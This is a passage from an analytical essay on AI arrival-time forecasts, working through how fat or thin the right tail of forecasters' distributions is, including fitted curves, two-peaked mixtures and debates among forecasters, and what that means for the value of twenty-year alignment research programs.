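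One forecaster felt that a model was overconfident, and the resulting adjustment raised the probability that the automated coder would arrive after January 2030 from 30% to 40%, an increase of a third. It roughly doubled the probability of arrival after January 2035, from a little over 10% to 20%. If a research program had to finish before the automated coder arrived, the adjustment would also have roughly doubled the expected value of a program due to finish in January 2035.

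Halstead's reasons were that the model might leave out unknown obstacles, and that problems with AI systems' epistemics and alignment could become the bottleneck even if their technical skills kept improving. Other evidence pointed the other way, including early results suggesting that AI matched human experts' research taste on some tasks. But considerations like these can't establish that the right figure for 2035 is 80% rather than 75% or 85%, and the tail is two-thirds larger at 75% than at 85%.

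Daniel Kokotajlo used the same model but adjusted his forecast in the opposite direction, making it slightly more confident than the model's output because three different ways of extrapolating AI progress had given him almost the same answer.

### Why a track record can't settle it

People normally judge forecasters by their calibration. For example, the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Checking this requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies as one of the things the field lacks. A twenty-year forecast can't be fully checked until the twenty years have passed.

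A few old forecasts can now be checked. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from about 1972 in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. Twenty years made up 17% of the answers, and more than fifty years made up 25%. The twenty-year answers turned out wrong in 1992, but nobody could confirm the longest ones until about 2022, too late to help anyone in the 1970s decide whom to trust.

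In the running example, two forecasters agree completely about the first ten years but put S(20) at 8% and 20%. Both give a 75% chance that AI arrives within those ten years. If it does, their scores will be identical, and nobody will ever find out whose forecast for later years was better. Testing them on many AI milestones would help less than it seems, because the same breakthrough or slowdown would affect most of the milestones together.

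Recent scoring exercises test the near-term part of the curve. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

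Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that a different group did better, with mostly accurate median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research. Ninety percent of that group expected AI to surpass human abilities broadly by 2040. Their accuracy over one year is a reason to take their views on the next year or two seriously, but it doesn't test their views on the 2040s.

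Todd's findings are good evidence that many forecasts put too little probability on the next few years, but correcting this doesn't determine S(20). A forecaster who adds 10 percentage points to the next two years could take them all from years 4 to 10, which would leave S(20) unchanged, or all from the years after 2046, which could cut S(20) from 20% to 10%. Eighteen months of results can't show which correction is right.

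Early results can sometimes show that a long-range forecast was too late. AI Impacts, which runs the survey that Grace and colleagues analysed, has since published a 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median answer in that round was that AI would not solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. A run of such surprises would be reason to distrust the late dates in those surveys. It takes much longer to discover that a forecast's late tail is too thin, because the only proof is that the AI being forecast still hasn't arrived decades later.

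### Asking about the date that matters

The practical remedy is to ask forecasters for P(T > D), the probability that transformative AI arrives after the program matures. For a twenty-year program starting in late 2026, they might be asked, "What is the probability that nobody will have built transformative AI by the end of 2046?" They should also give the probability that nobody ever will, because the program gains nothing if transformative AI is never built.

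One more answer from a forecaster can narrow the possibilities a lot. Suppose a forecaster with the running example's quartiles puts S(20) at 15%. Without that answer, S(20) could be anywhere from 0% to 25%. The answer also constrains the later part of the curve. Years 10 to 20 now contain 10% of the probability, an average of 1% a year. If the forecast has a single peak, S(t) can fall by at most 1 percentage point a year after that, so the lower bounds on S(25) and S(30) rise from zero to 10% and 5%.

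The expert panel in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave a 20% chance of no agreed AGI before 2100. The panel was asked about that date directly, so the figure doesn't have to be extrapolated from earlier dates. A planner with a twenty-year program would want the same kind of question asked about 2046.

The limits worked out earlier also help check an answer. Anything above 25% contradicts the forecaster's own upper quartile. An answer of 3% is possible, but it implies that the average chance of arrival rises from about 11% a year between years 4 and 10 to about 19% a year between years 10 and 20. The forecaster may have a good reason to expect this rise, or may not have noticed it and may want to change one of the numbers.

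Asking forecasters directly for P(T > D) is still subject to the framing problem, because it is a fixed-years question. In the 2023 survey, S(20) for all tasks was 70% with fixed-years questions and 50% with fixed-probability questions, so asking directly may well make slow programs look better. A planner can ask half the forecasters for P(T > D) and the other half for the dates by which they are 75% and 90% sure that AI will have arrived. If the two sets of answers conflict, calculating the program's value from both is safer than choosing one.

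Small probabilities are also hard to state precisely. Someone who thinks in steps of 5 percentage points may treat the choice between 5% and 10% for S(20) as rounding, but the program is worth twice as much at 10%.

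## One-peaked forecasts with thin and fat right tails

Planners who can't ask a forecaster about year 20 have to extrapolate from the published quartiles. They usually pick a family of curves, find the one that passes through the known points and read off S(20). This gives a single number instead of the 8% to 25% range found earlier for the running example, and the choice of family largely determines that number.

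### Fitting a curve to the quartiles

Four common distribution families are enough to show how much the choice of family matters. In the formulas below, m is the median, q is the upper quartile, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below z.

| Family | S(t) | Value that fits m = 4 and q = 10 | Most likely time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/m) | None, since it has only m | At once |
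| Weibull | 2^(−(t/m)^k) | k = ln 2 / ln(q/m) = 0.756 | At once |
| Lognormal | 1 − Φ(ln(t/m)/σ) | σ = ln(q/m) / 0.6745 = 1.358 | After about 8 months |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/m)^β) | β = ln 3 / ln(q/m) = 1.199 | After about 6 months |

The exponential is the constant curve used earlier. Its probability per year only declines, as does the fitted Weibull's, so both can be thought of as one-peaked curves that peak at the start.

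The lognormal calculation goes as follows. A lognormal forecast is one in which the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve. The centre of that bell curve is ln 4 = 1.386. On any bell curve, the upper quartile is 0.6745 standard deviations above the centre, so

σ = (ln 10 − ln 4) / 0.6745 = 0.9163 / 0.6745 = 1.358.

Year 20 is then (ln 20 − ln 4) / 1.358 = 1.185 standard deviations above the centre. The share of a bell curve beyond that point is 1 − Φ(1.185), so S(20) = 11.8%.

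The same steps give the rest of the table.

| Curve | S(1.5) | S(20) | S(30) | S(50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, median only | 77.1% | 3.1% | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| Weibull | 71.9% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 0.9% |
| Lognormal | 76.5% | 11.8% | 6.9% | 3.1% |
| Log-logistic | 76.4% | 12.7% | 8.2% | 4.6% |

Depending on which of the three curves that match both quartiles is used, the value of a twenty-year program varies by about a third, that of a thirty-year program by a factor of two, and that of a fifty-year program by a factor of five.

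The exponential gives a much lower figure at year 20, mostly because it isn't fitted to the upper quartile. The curve behind the earlier 7.9% minimum also has an exponential tail, but it matches both quartiles. A planner who knows only the median can therefore make a large error by assuming an exponential. Choosing the wrong family matters much less if the planner also uses the upper quartile.

All three two-parameter curves have fat tails, but some are fatter than others. The first four halvings take about 4, 6, 7 and 8 years for the Weibull, and about 4, 6, 10 and 18 years for the log-logistic.

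Comparing the upper quartile with twice the median is a quick way to tell whether quartiles suggest a fat tail. The two are equal in an exponential forecast. The running example has an upper quartile of 10 and a median of 4, so its tail is fatter than exponential, at least up to year 10. If the upper quartile were 7, the fitted Weibull would have a thin tail and S(20) would be 0.6%, compared with 2.6% for the lognormal and 4.1% for the log-logistic. The choice of distribution family matters much more in that case, because year 20 is further out in the tail of a narrower forecast.

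The estimate also depends on which points the curve is fitted to. A Weibull fitted to the lower quartile and the median of the running example gives an S(20) of 5.3%, not 9.6%, and it misses the upper quartile. For a slow program, it is better to fit the later points and use the lower quartile as a check. The Weibull then does slightly worse than the others, with 72% at 1.5 years where the forecast has 75%. This is weak evidence against it, since the quartiles are rounded and a curve's fit in the first eighteen months has little bearing on its accuracy in the third decade.

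### Why an unknown rate produces a fat tail

Uncertainty about the hazard produces fat tails, so they aren't just an arbitrary choice of formula. Suppose AI has the same hazard every year, and a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to 0.5 and 0.05. After twenty years, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived is almost zero under the higher hazard and e^(−1), or 37%, under the lower one, so S(20) is about 18%. Averaging the two hazards first would give 0.275 a year and an S(20) of only 0.4%.

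Each year without AI makes the lower hazard more likely. In this example, its probability rises from 50% to 86% over four years. The forecaster's estimate of the hazard keeps falling even though the true hazard is constant, so the tail shrinks more and more slowly.

With only two possible hazards, the tail eventually becomes exponential again, because the lower one accounts for nearly all of it. A forecaster who allows for a continuous range of hazards down to zero gets a tail that stays fat. The usual way to describe such a range is a gamma distribution, which gives each hazard h the probability density

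b^a × h^(a−1) × e^(−bh) / Γ(a),

where a and b are positive numbers that set the average and the spread, and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the total 1. If the hazard is h, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−ht). Averaging this over all possible hazards gives

S(t) = b^a / Γ(a) × ∫ h^(a−1) e^(−(b+t)h) dh.

The integral has the same form as the one that defines the gamma distribution, with b + t in place of b, so it equals Γ(a) / (b + t)^a. The Γ(a) terms cancel, which leaves

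S(t) = (b / (b + t))^a = (1 + t/b)^(−a).

This is a power law. Any single hazard would imply an exponential decline, but uncertainty about the hazard makes the forecast fall far more slowly. The estimated hazard starts at a/b and drops to a/(b + t) after t years without AI.

With a = 1 and b = 4, the formula becomes 4/(4 + t), the falling curve used earlier. It gives 17% at year 20 but leaves slightly too much probability beyond year 10 to fit the running example. Matching both the median and the upper quartile requires (1 + 4/b)² = 1 + 10/b, which gives b = 8, and then a = 1.71. This curve gives 11.7% at year 20 and 7.0% at year 30, almost the same as the lognormal. It also gives 74.5% at 1.5 years, the closest of any of these curves to the lower quartile, though it wasn't fitted to that point.

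That is a reason, though not a very strong one, to take about 12% as a central estimate for a twenty-year program in the running example. The far tail depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to hazards close to zero, and there is little evidence about those. If the forecaster is sure the hazard is at least 0.03, a refitted curve gives 11.0% at year 20 and 5.8% at year 30, so this minimum makes little difference to most slow programs. At year 100, however, it cuts the tail from 1.2% to 0.2%.

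### Why forecasters disagree about the tail

The gamma curve represents a forecaster who gradually learns about a fixed hazard, but the hazard itself might also fall. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which describes the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, argues that the inputs to AI progress can't keep growing at their current rates forever because chip production, investment, energy and the supply of researchers all have limits. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) expected growth in computing power, or compute, to start slowing about four years later.

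Slower growth stretches out the late part of a forecast. Suppose progress adds one unit a year for five years and then a quarter of a unit a year. If transformative AI needs four more units, it arrives in year 4. If it needs six, it arrives in year 9, and if it needs eight, it arrives in year 17. Evenly spaced guesses about the difficulty turn into dates that are further and further apart. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecasts, the AI Futures Project replied that evidence for longer timelines might leave its forecasters less confident, partly because compute and human labour grow more slowly in later years, which spreads the uncertainty over more of them.

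A slowdown in compute can also slow the search for better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the speed of algorithmic progress as proportional to A^(1−x) × E^y, where A is the level algorithms have reached, E is the compute used for experiments, and x and y are positive. A positive x means that ideas get harder to find. If E grows at a steady rate, A eventually grows at y/x times that rate, so halving the growth rate of E eventually halves the growth rate of A.

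The paper assumes that compute, not research labour, is the main bottleneck, and acknowledges that this rules out a runaway acceleration in which AI systems improve their own software without more hardware. People who expect a thin tail tend to disagree on this point. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* itself says that automating AI research could bend the trend upwards, and a hazard that rises over time gives a tail thinner than an exponential.

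Dario Amodei's forecast has one of the thinnest right tails. Ord's Forethought essay quotes his statement from early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. If "almost certainly" means 95%, S(20) can't be more than 5%, whichever curve one fits. Epoch AI's older *Direct Approach Interactive Model* gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050 if past trends in compute and algorithms continue. Epoch presents the model as an illustration of what extrapolation implies, not as its overall view, and people with fat-tailed forecasts doubt that the trends will continue.

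Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate between him and Abram Demski, both alignment researchers, covers the conceptual side of the disagreement. Benson-Tilsen thinks a very capable mind needs many algorithmic ideas that nobody has yet. Demski, who gave about a 50% chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029, replied that AI developers don't need to foresee every obstacle because they can keep trying after each failure. He also argued that AI only has to become good enough at AI research to speed up the remaining progress, even if it can't yet match people at everything.

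One of Benson-Tilsen's reasons was that AI systems did poorly on truly novel tasks. That argument is weaker now that AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. But mathematical results are unusually easy to check, and *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026) treats the gap between clean tasks and messy real-world ones as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

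Many of these arguments for a thin tail are arguments that AI will arrive soon, so they mainly affect how much probability is left at year 10. The shape of the curve after that depends on what the world would be like if AI still hadn't arrived. In most such cases, automated research would have failed to speed up progress as expected, or governments would have held it back. It seems reasonable to expect slower progress in those cases than in the average case today. Someone persuaded by Demski can therefore cut S(10) from 25% to 10% and still think the remaining 10% should shrink slowly.

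### Two forecasters with long tails

Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for top-expert-dominating AI is a good test because two accounts of its tail are available. Ord describes the forecast as peaking in 2028, with only 27% of the probability falling by then, a median of 2030, and a 90% date some time after 2050. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives the median as December 2030.

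Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors had pushed back their forecast, but the newspapers compared the most likely year (the peak) in the old forecast with a median in the new one. The median tends to be later than the peak in a forecast with a long right tail, so part of the reported delay came from switching measures.

Ord also divides the forecast by US presidential term. The current term has 28% of the probability, the next has 35% and the one after has 13%, which leaves 24% after January 2037. The average hazard therefore rises from about 0.11 a year in the current term to 0.17 in the next, then falls to 0.11 in the one after.

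How fat the tail is after 2037 depends on whose account one uses. Ord's reading implies that at least 10% of the probability lies beyond 2050. The average hazard between 2037 and 2050 is then no more than about 0.06, and the tail is clearly fat. But on 30 December 2025, Kokotajlo put the chance of no AGI even in 2050 at "say, still 6%". That makes the average hazard about 0.10, hardly lower than before 2037, and the tail close to exponential. A twenty-year program begun at the start of 2026 would have kept about 14% of its payoff on Ord's reading and about 10% on Kokotajlo's figure.

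The two may not have meant the same thing by "AGI", and Kokotajlo was clearly giving a rough number. Fitted curves can't determine the probability beyond 2050, because Weibull, lognormal and log-logistic curves through his median and the 24% point give 5%, 8% and 9% respectively.

The forecast is also out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI had improved at coding faster than he expected. By August, his forecast for an automated coder, which excluded slowdowns, had a thin tail. Its 90% date was 2.9 times as far away as its median. That ratio is 3.3 in an exponential forecast, and it was about 10 for Halstead and 13 for Lifland.

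The milestone also matters here. A reader of Ord's Forethought essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165.

Lifland's earlier forecast for an automated coder shows that even a lognormal's right tail can be too thin. In December 2025 he put the 10% date in mid-2027, the median in mid-2032 and the 90% date in 2085, which are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the start of 2026. On a lognormal or log-logistic curve, the ratio of the 90% time to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10% time. Lifland's first two dates would therefore put the 90% date about 28 years out, in 2054. A lognormal through the first two dates gives an S(20) of 16%, and one through the last two gives 26%.

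Much of this tail came from Lifland's judgement. The model's 90% date was 2062, and he moved it to 2085 while moving the median by less than two years. His main reasons were possible mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Slow programs depend on these later years, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* warns that the model is more likely to be wrong the further ahead it runs, and that its creators wouldn't confidently extrapolate their main trend for thirty years.

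Benson-Tilsen's 2023 forecast has a much later median, around 2075, with a long tail beyond it. He gave AGI a 3–10% chance of arriving within 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance of arriving in the 45 or so years after that, and he stressed that these numbers were rough guesses. If the probability is spread evenly within each period, AGI has a roughly 75–90% chance of arriving after 2046, so a twenty-year program loses little of its value under this forecast. He later said that he still basically held these views, and in the 2025 debate he restated the argument without new numbers.

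He gave several reasons for the long tail. AGI might be extremely hard to build, civilisation might collapse, and there is a small chance that people will agree not to build it for a long time. An agreement would give a slow research program more time, but a collapse would probably stop the program too, so planners should leave the probability of collapse out of S(20).

Benson-Tilsen also suggested how someone could build such a forecast from parts, starting with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the time needed to complete a number of steps in sequence when each step has the same constant hazard. If AGI needs n more insights and the hazard for each is h, then

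S(t) = e^(−ht) × [1 + ht + (ht)²/2! + … + (ht)^(n−1)/(n−1)!].

Suppose each insight takes four years on average, so that h = 0.25. Then S(20) is 0.7% if AGI needs one insight, 4% if it needs two, and 44% if it needs five. A forecaster who thinks these three cases equally likely has a median of about eight years and an S(20) of 16%. About nine-tenths of that 16% comes from the five-insight case, so the value of a twenty-year program depends almost entirely on how likely the forecaster thinks that case is.

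The tail of a mixture like this is still eventually exponential. As a second step, Benson-Tilsen proposed stretching the whole distribution to reflect uncertainty about how many people will do original AI research. This makes h uncertain, and if h could be close to zero, the tail becomes fat, as in the gamma calculation.

### When the program's finishing date is uncertain

Fitted curves also make it easier to deal with an uncertain maturation time. If the arrival time T and the maturation time R are both lognormal and independent, a shortcut replaces the integral. The program finishes first when ln R is less than ln T. The difference between two independent bell curves is another bell curve, whose variance is the sum of the two variances. So the chance of finishing first is

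P(R < T) = Φ((μ_T − μ_R) / √(σ_T² + σ_R²)),

where μ_T and μ_R are the logarithms of the two medians, and σ_T and σ_R measure the spread.

For a program with a median of 20 years, the numerator is ln 4 − ln 20 = −1.609. With σ_T = 1.358 and σ_R = 0.5, the denominator is √(1.846 + 0.25) = 1.448. The chance of finishing first is therefore Φ(−1.11), or 13.3%. The table compares this with the result for the constant curve, which requires numerical integration.

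| σ_R | Middle half of finishing times | Chance of finishing within 10 years | Finishes first, lognormal forecast | Finishes first, constant curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exactly 20 years | 0% | 11.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.5 | 14 to 28 years | 8% | 13.3% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 10 to 39 years | 24% | 17.0% | 11.8% |

Uncertainty about how long the slow program will take helps it, because finishing early raises its chance of success more than finishing late lowers it. On the lognormal forecast, taking 10 years instead of 20 raises the chance from 12% to 25%, while taking 40 years lowers it only to about 5%. Uncertainty hurts a program whose median is shorter than AI's. A program that takes exactly two years has a 70% chance of finishing first, but with σ_R = 1 the chance falls to 66%.

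Uncertainty about when the program will finish also makes the shape of the forecast less important. If the finishing time is known exactly, the program is almost four times as valuable under the lognormal forecast as under the constant curve. With σ_R = 1, the ratio is only about 1.4, because much of the program's chance of success now comes from finishing early, when the two forecasts roughly agree.

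A planner should therefore be careful about claiming a large σ_R. With σ_R = 1, the program has a 24% chance of finishing in half its median time or less. That may be realistic for a search that could succeed with one lucky idea, but not for work like the 25-year serial steps in Soares's toy model. A lognormal has no minimum duration, so it would overstate such a project's chance of finishing early.

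The chance of finishing first also depends on whether a research leader's "about twenty years" is a median or an average. The table treats it as the median. If it is the average and σ_R is 1, the median is only 12 years, because a few very late finishes pull the average up. The chance of finishing first then rises from 17% to 26%.

The shortcut assumes the two dates are independent. If the same conceptual problems slow both AI and the alignment program, the program will tend to finish late when AI arrives late. If ρ is the correlation between ln T and ln R, the quantity under the square root becomes σ_T² + σ_R² − 2ρσ_Tσ_R. With σ_R = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the program's chance of finishing before AI arrives falls from 17% to 9%, which is lower than if the program took exactly twenty years.

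## Two-peaked forecasts: AI soon or after a long delay

The curves fitted so far all peak early and then decline smoothly. But some forecasters think that either current methods will produce transformative AI within a few years, or something important is missing and the wait could last decades. Abram Demski, in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, says that his timelines split into roughly two scenarios, a shorter and a longer one. A forecast like this can have two peaks, and the value of a twenty-year program then depends almost entirely on the later peak.

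### The mixture formula

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for slowdowns. If p is the probability of the late scenario, and S_near(t) and S_late(t) are the survival curves in the two scenarios, then

S(t) = (1 − p) × S_near(t) + p × S_late(t).

For a slow program, the first term is close to zero, because the near scenario leaves almost no chance that AI takes twenty years. So S(D) is about p × S_late(D), and the program's expected value is

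V ≈ v × p × S_late(D).

The estimate therefore depends on how likely the late scenario is and when AI would arrive in it. The estimate hardly changes if the near scenario means 2030 rather than 2027, though much of the public debate is about that difference.

### Two forecasts with the same quartiles

Suppose the running example is a mixture with 75% on the near scenario and 25% on the late one. To match the quartiles, the chance that AI has not arrived under the near scenario must be two-thirds at 1.5 years, one-third at four years, and almost zero at ten. At year 4, for example, the overall chance that AI has not arrived is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 = 0.50.

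Suppose the late arrival date follows a bell curve centred on year 30, with a standard deviation of six years. Year 20 is 1.67 standard deviations before the centre, so S_late(20) is 95% and S(20) is 0.25 × 95%, or about 24%. If the bell curve is instead centred on year 15 with a standard deviation of two years, year 20 is 2.5 standard deviations after the centre, so S_late(20) is 0.6% and S(20) is about 0.2%.

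| Forecast | S(10) | S(15) | S(20) | S(30) | S(40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks, late one at year 30 | 25% | 25% | 24% | 12.5% | 1.2% |
| Two peaks, late one at year 15 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| One peak, lognormal | 25% | 17% | 12% | 7% | 4.5% |

A twenty-year program is about 150 times as valuable under the first forecast as under the second, although both have the same quartiles and put the same weight on the late scenario. The first forecast is almost at the 25% ceiling worked out earlier. The second is far below the 8% floor, because that floor assumed the yearly chance of arrival never rises after the median, and in this forecast it rises steeply as the second peak approaches.

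A late second peak helps only some slow programs. With the peak at year 30, a forty-year program is less likely to finish before AI arrives than it would be under the lognormal. Because AI is unlikely to arrive between the peaks, a twenty-year program has almost the same chance of finishing in time as a ten-year one, whereas under the lognormal the extra decade halves the chance.

The quartiles don't fix the weight of the late scenario at 25% either. If the near scenario has a constant yearly chance of about 20%, some of its probability lies beyond year 10, so the late scenario's weight has to drop to about 16% to match the quartiles. With the late peak at year 30, S(20) is then 17% instead of 24%.

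People's stated weights are also rough. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, last updated in October 2026, gives a 40% chance of a fast scenario, in which AI has transformative effects within the next few years. It gives 30% to a medium scenario, in which this happens before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a long scenario in which the world looks fairly normal for decades. These figures are conditional on no major pause, and the article says they can change by 25 percentage points from day to day. If all of the last 30% lies more than twenty years away, a twenty-year program keeps 30% of its value, but a 25-point shift would make that 5% or 55%.

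### Why there might be two peaks

One reason to expect two peaks is that current methods might lack an important idea. In 2016, Demski privately gave deep learning, the method behind today's AI, a 50% chance of being the right approach to AGI. He was later surprised that AI became so fluent in conversation without gaining as much understanding as he had expected. In his shorter scenario, today's systems are like the first aeroplanes, and the missing abilities will come with time. In his longer scenario, fluency needs less general intelligence than people thought, so it is weaker evidence that AGI is close.

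Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), made a practical version of the argument in June 2025. He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, and found it hard to get normal, humanlike work out of them because they lacked some fundamental capabilities. Models have improved a great deal since then, so his experience is weak evidence about what they lack now. Toby Ord's version doesn't depend on any particular failure. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) reports Ord's view that AI may have one more layer of capability to master, or ten, and that we can't tell which from success on current benchmarks.

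Another reason is that the inputs to AI progress are expected to grow more slowly. 80,000 Hours explains that AI chips already take up about half of the world's most advanced chip production. After one more doubling, supply would depend on how fast Taiwan's TSMC could build new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. From 2029, chip production might grow by only 20% a year, even with ASML working at full capacity. Including gains in chip efficiency, computing power for AI would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three to five times a year recently. Progress that used to take two years would then take three to five years, or five to seven if the research workforce also stopped growing quickly.

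Money could also run short. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that companies could build trillion-dollar computing clusters within about five years, but that this is probably close to the limit of what the US economy could sustain. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance of it arriving in any given year would start to fall. Demski expects the yearly chance of superintelligence to plummet after a similar date.

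*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates how long the delay might be, using OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute. It measures AI progress by the length of the software tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete with a given reliability. On the slower path, AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins.

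The model used data up to 2025, when the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. 80,000 Hours puts the more recent doubling time at four months. At that speed, AI would pass more milestones before compute growth slowed, and the delays would be shorter.

The newest argument is that a superhuman AI researcher might not quickly lead to AI that beats top experts in every field, because progress would still depend on outside factors, such as collecting data in fields other than AI research. Tadepalli, responding to the AI Futures Project's November forecast of such a researcher in 2027, says that people with long timelines usually doubt the transition would be quick for this reason. He finds this plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

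Ord's doubt rests on how models improved quickly at mathematics and coding, where they could attempt a problem many times and check each answer. An AI that learned to run a café in the same way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord adds that even a superintelligent system might need six months to twenty years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job.

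If this is right, the superhuman researcher could arrive soon and the expert-beating system much later. The delay doesn't help a slow alignment program if the deadline is the arrival of the superhuman researcher. But the obstacles that cause the delay might also keep a misaligned researcher's successors from becoming dangerous, which would move the deadline later.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance explains as much of Anthropic's recent acceleration as METR's report suggests. METR didn't rule out a large contribution from the compute used for experiments. One model implies that if this compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic did expand its experiment compute, since more productive researchers can use more experiments.

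Tadepalli then tests his earlier assumption that AI makes Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. If that were true, he calculates, the company would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier AI. Tadepalli calculates from this that AI makes the researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 10–12% faster. OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the answers leave out any speed-up the older model provided. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

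These points are relevant to how much probability the near scenario gets. With the late peak at year 30, each percentage point of probability moved from the near scenario to the late one adds almost one percentage point to S(20).

### Whether the gap would survive uncertainty

Most of these arguments support a lower yearly chance of AI arriving after 2030, not a second peak. Slower growth in compute spreads the later probability over more years, but it doesn't make the yearly chance rise again. 80,000 Hours expects progress to slow gradually, not to stop suddenly. A second peak would require some reason for AI to become more likely at a particular later time.

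A user of the online forum LessWrong asked how bimodal other people's AGI timelines were. The example was somebody who expects AGI before 2050, but who would conclude, if it hadn't arrived by then, that AGI was impossible, that it needed much more advanced technology, or that civilisation had collapsed. One reply described a forecast with a bump within two decades from ordinary progress in deep learning, and perhaps another at some unknown date from brain simulation. The chance of a major scientific breakthrough added no bump, since one could have happened yesterday. Another person guessed that the forecast should follow a power law. A few replies can't show how common two-peaked forecasts are, but they raise two points that affect the estimate.

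If AI depends on a breakthrough that could come at any time, the late scenario has a roughly constant hazard and no peak. Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI has not arrived by year 10, and the hazard after that is 0.03 a year. The chance that it has not arrived by year 20, S(20), is then 25% × e^(−0.3), or 18.5%. A twenty-year program therefore keeps a good part of its value even without a second peak.

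The person in the question also counts impossibility and collapse as part of the late scenario. As before, a planner should leave both out of p. If a third of the 25% is the probability that AI never arrives, a twenty-year program with the late peak at year 30 keeps 16% of its payoff instead of 24%.

Benson-Tilsen objected to the gap between the two peaks. He asked Demski why AGI should need either one more increase in computing power or several decades, when it might need a small, moderate or large change to the algorithms. He also contrasted Demski's view with drawing from an urn every year, with a 10% chance of AGI at each draw. In that case, five years without AGI would be no reason to expect a much longer wait.

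Demski answered that slowing growth in money and talent is a separate problem from doubts about whether deep learning can produce superintelligence at all. The slowdown causes the sharp drop around 2030. The doubts would grow more gradually but would lower the yearly chance further.

This is a good reason for the hazard to fall. But Demski also said that larger training runs alone would give no more than about a 10% chance of superintelligence by July 2030, so most of his near-term probability depended on new ideas. It is harder to predict when those will arrive than when a spending boom will end. By the end of the debate, he had lowered his probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from 50% to about 30%.

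A commenter on the debate defended a somewhat two-peaked forecast by asking how likely it was that AGI was two insights away, rather than one or many. Another replied that two peaks make sense for someone who has a very specific method in mind and thinks that if that method fails, nothing similar will work. The second commenter had never heard anyone describe such a method for AGI.

The worked mixture with a late peak at year 15 assumes that forecasters can predict the end of a long delay to within a few years. If the late peak's standard deviation is six years instead of two, and the near scenario is adjusted to keep the same quartiles, the dip between the peaks disappears. The probability per year then falls throughout, and S(20) rises from 0.2% to about 5%.

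Uncertainty about which obstacle would delay AI has a similar effect. Suppose there are five possible obstacles, each with a 5% chance of being the real one, and they would delay AI until about year 12, 18, 27, 40 or 60. If each date has a standard deviation of a fifth of its value, the five bumps merge into what looks like a single fat tail, and the probability per year declines steadily from about year 13. S(20) is 16%, compared with 12% for the lognormal.

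A narrow second peak needs a specific justification, such as an international agreement with a known expiry date. The case for a high probability of late arrival is stronger than the case for a gap, meaning a period of low probability between the two peaks. A forecast that pools several people's views can have two peaks because those people disagree, so the peaks are not evidence that any of them expects a gap.

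### What waiting teaches

The two-scenario picture does have one useful consequence even if the late scenario is spread out. As with the two possible hazards in the previous section, each year without transformative AI shifts probability towards the slower case. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the late scenario after t years without AI is

p / (p + (1 − p) × S_near(t)),

as long as t is too early for the late scenario to have produced AI. In the running example, the near scenario had only a one-third chance of lasting four years without AI. The late scenario therefore goes from 25% to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3), or 50%.

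Demski likewise says that the more he expects superintelligence before 2030, the more its absence would count against deep learning. We would learn little from waiting four years if S_near(4) is 90%, but a lot if it is 10%.

The table shows the chance that a twenty-year program would finish before AI arrives, if it began after a given wait and AI hadn't arrived by then.

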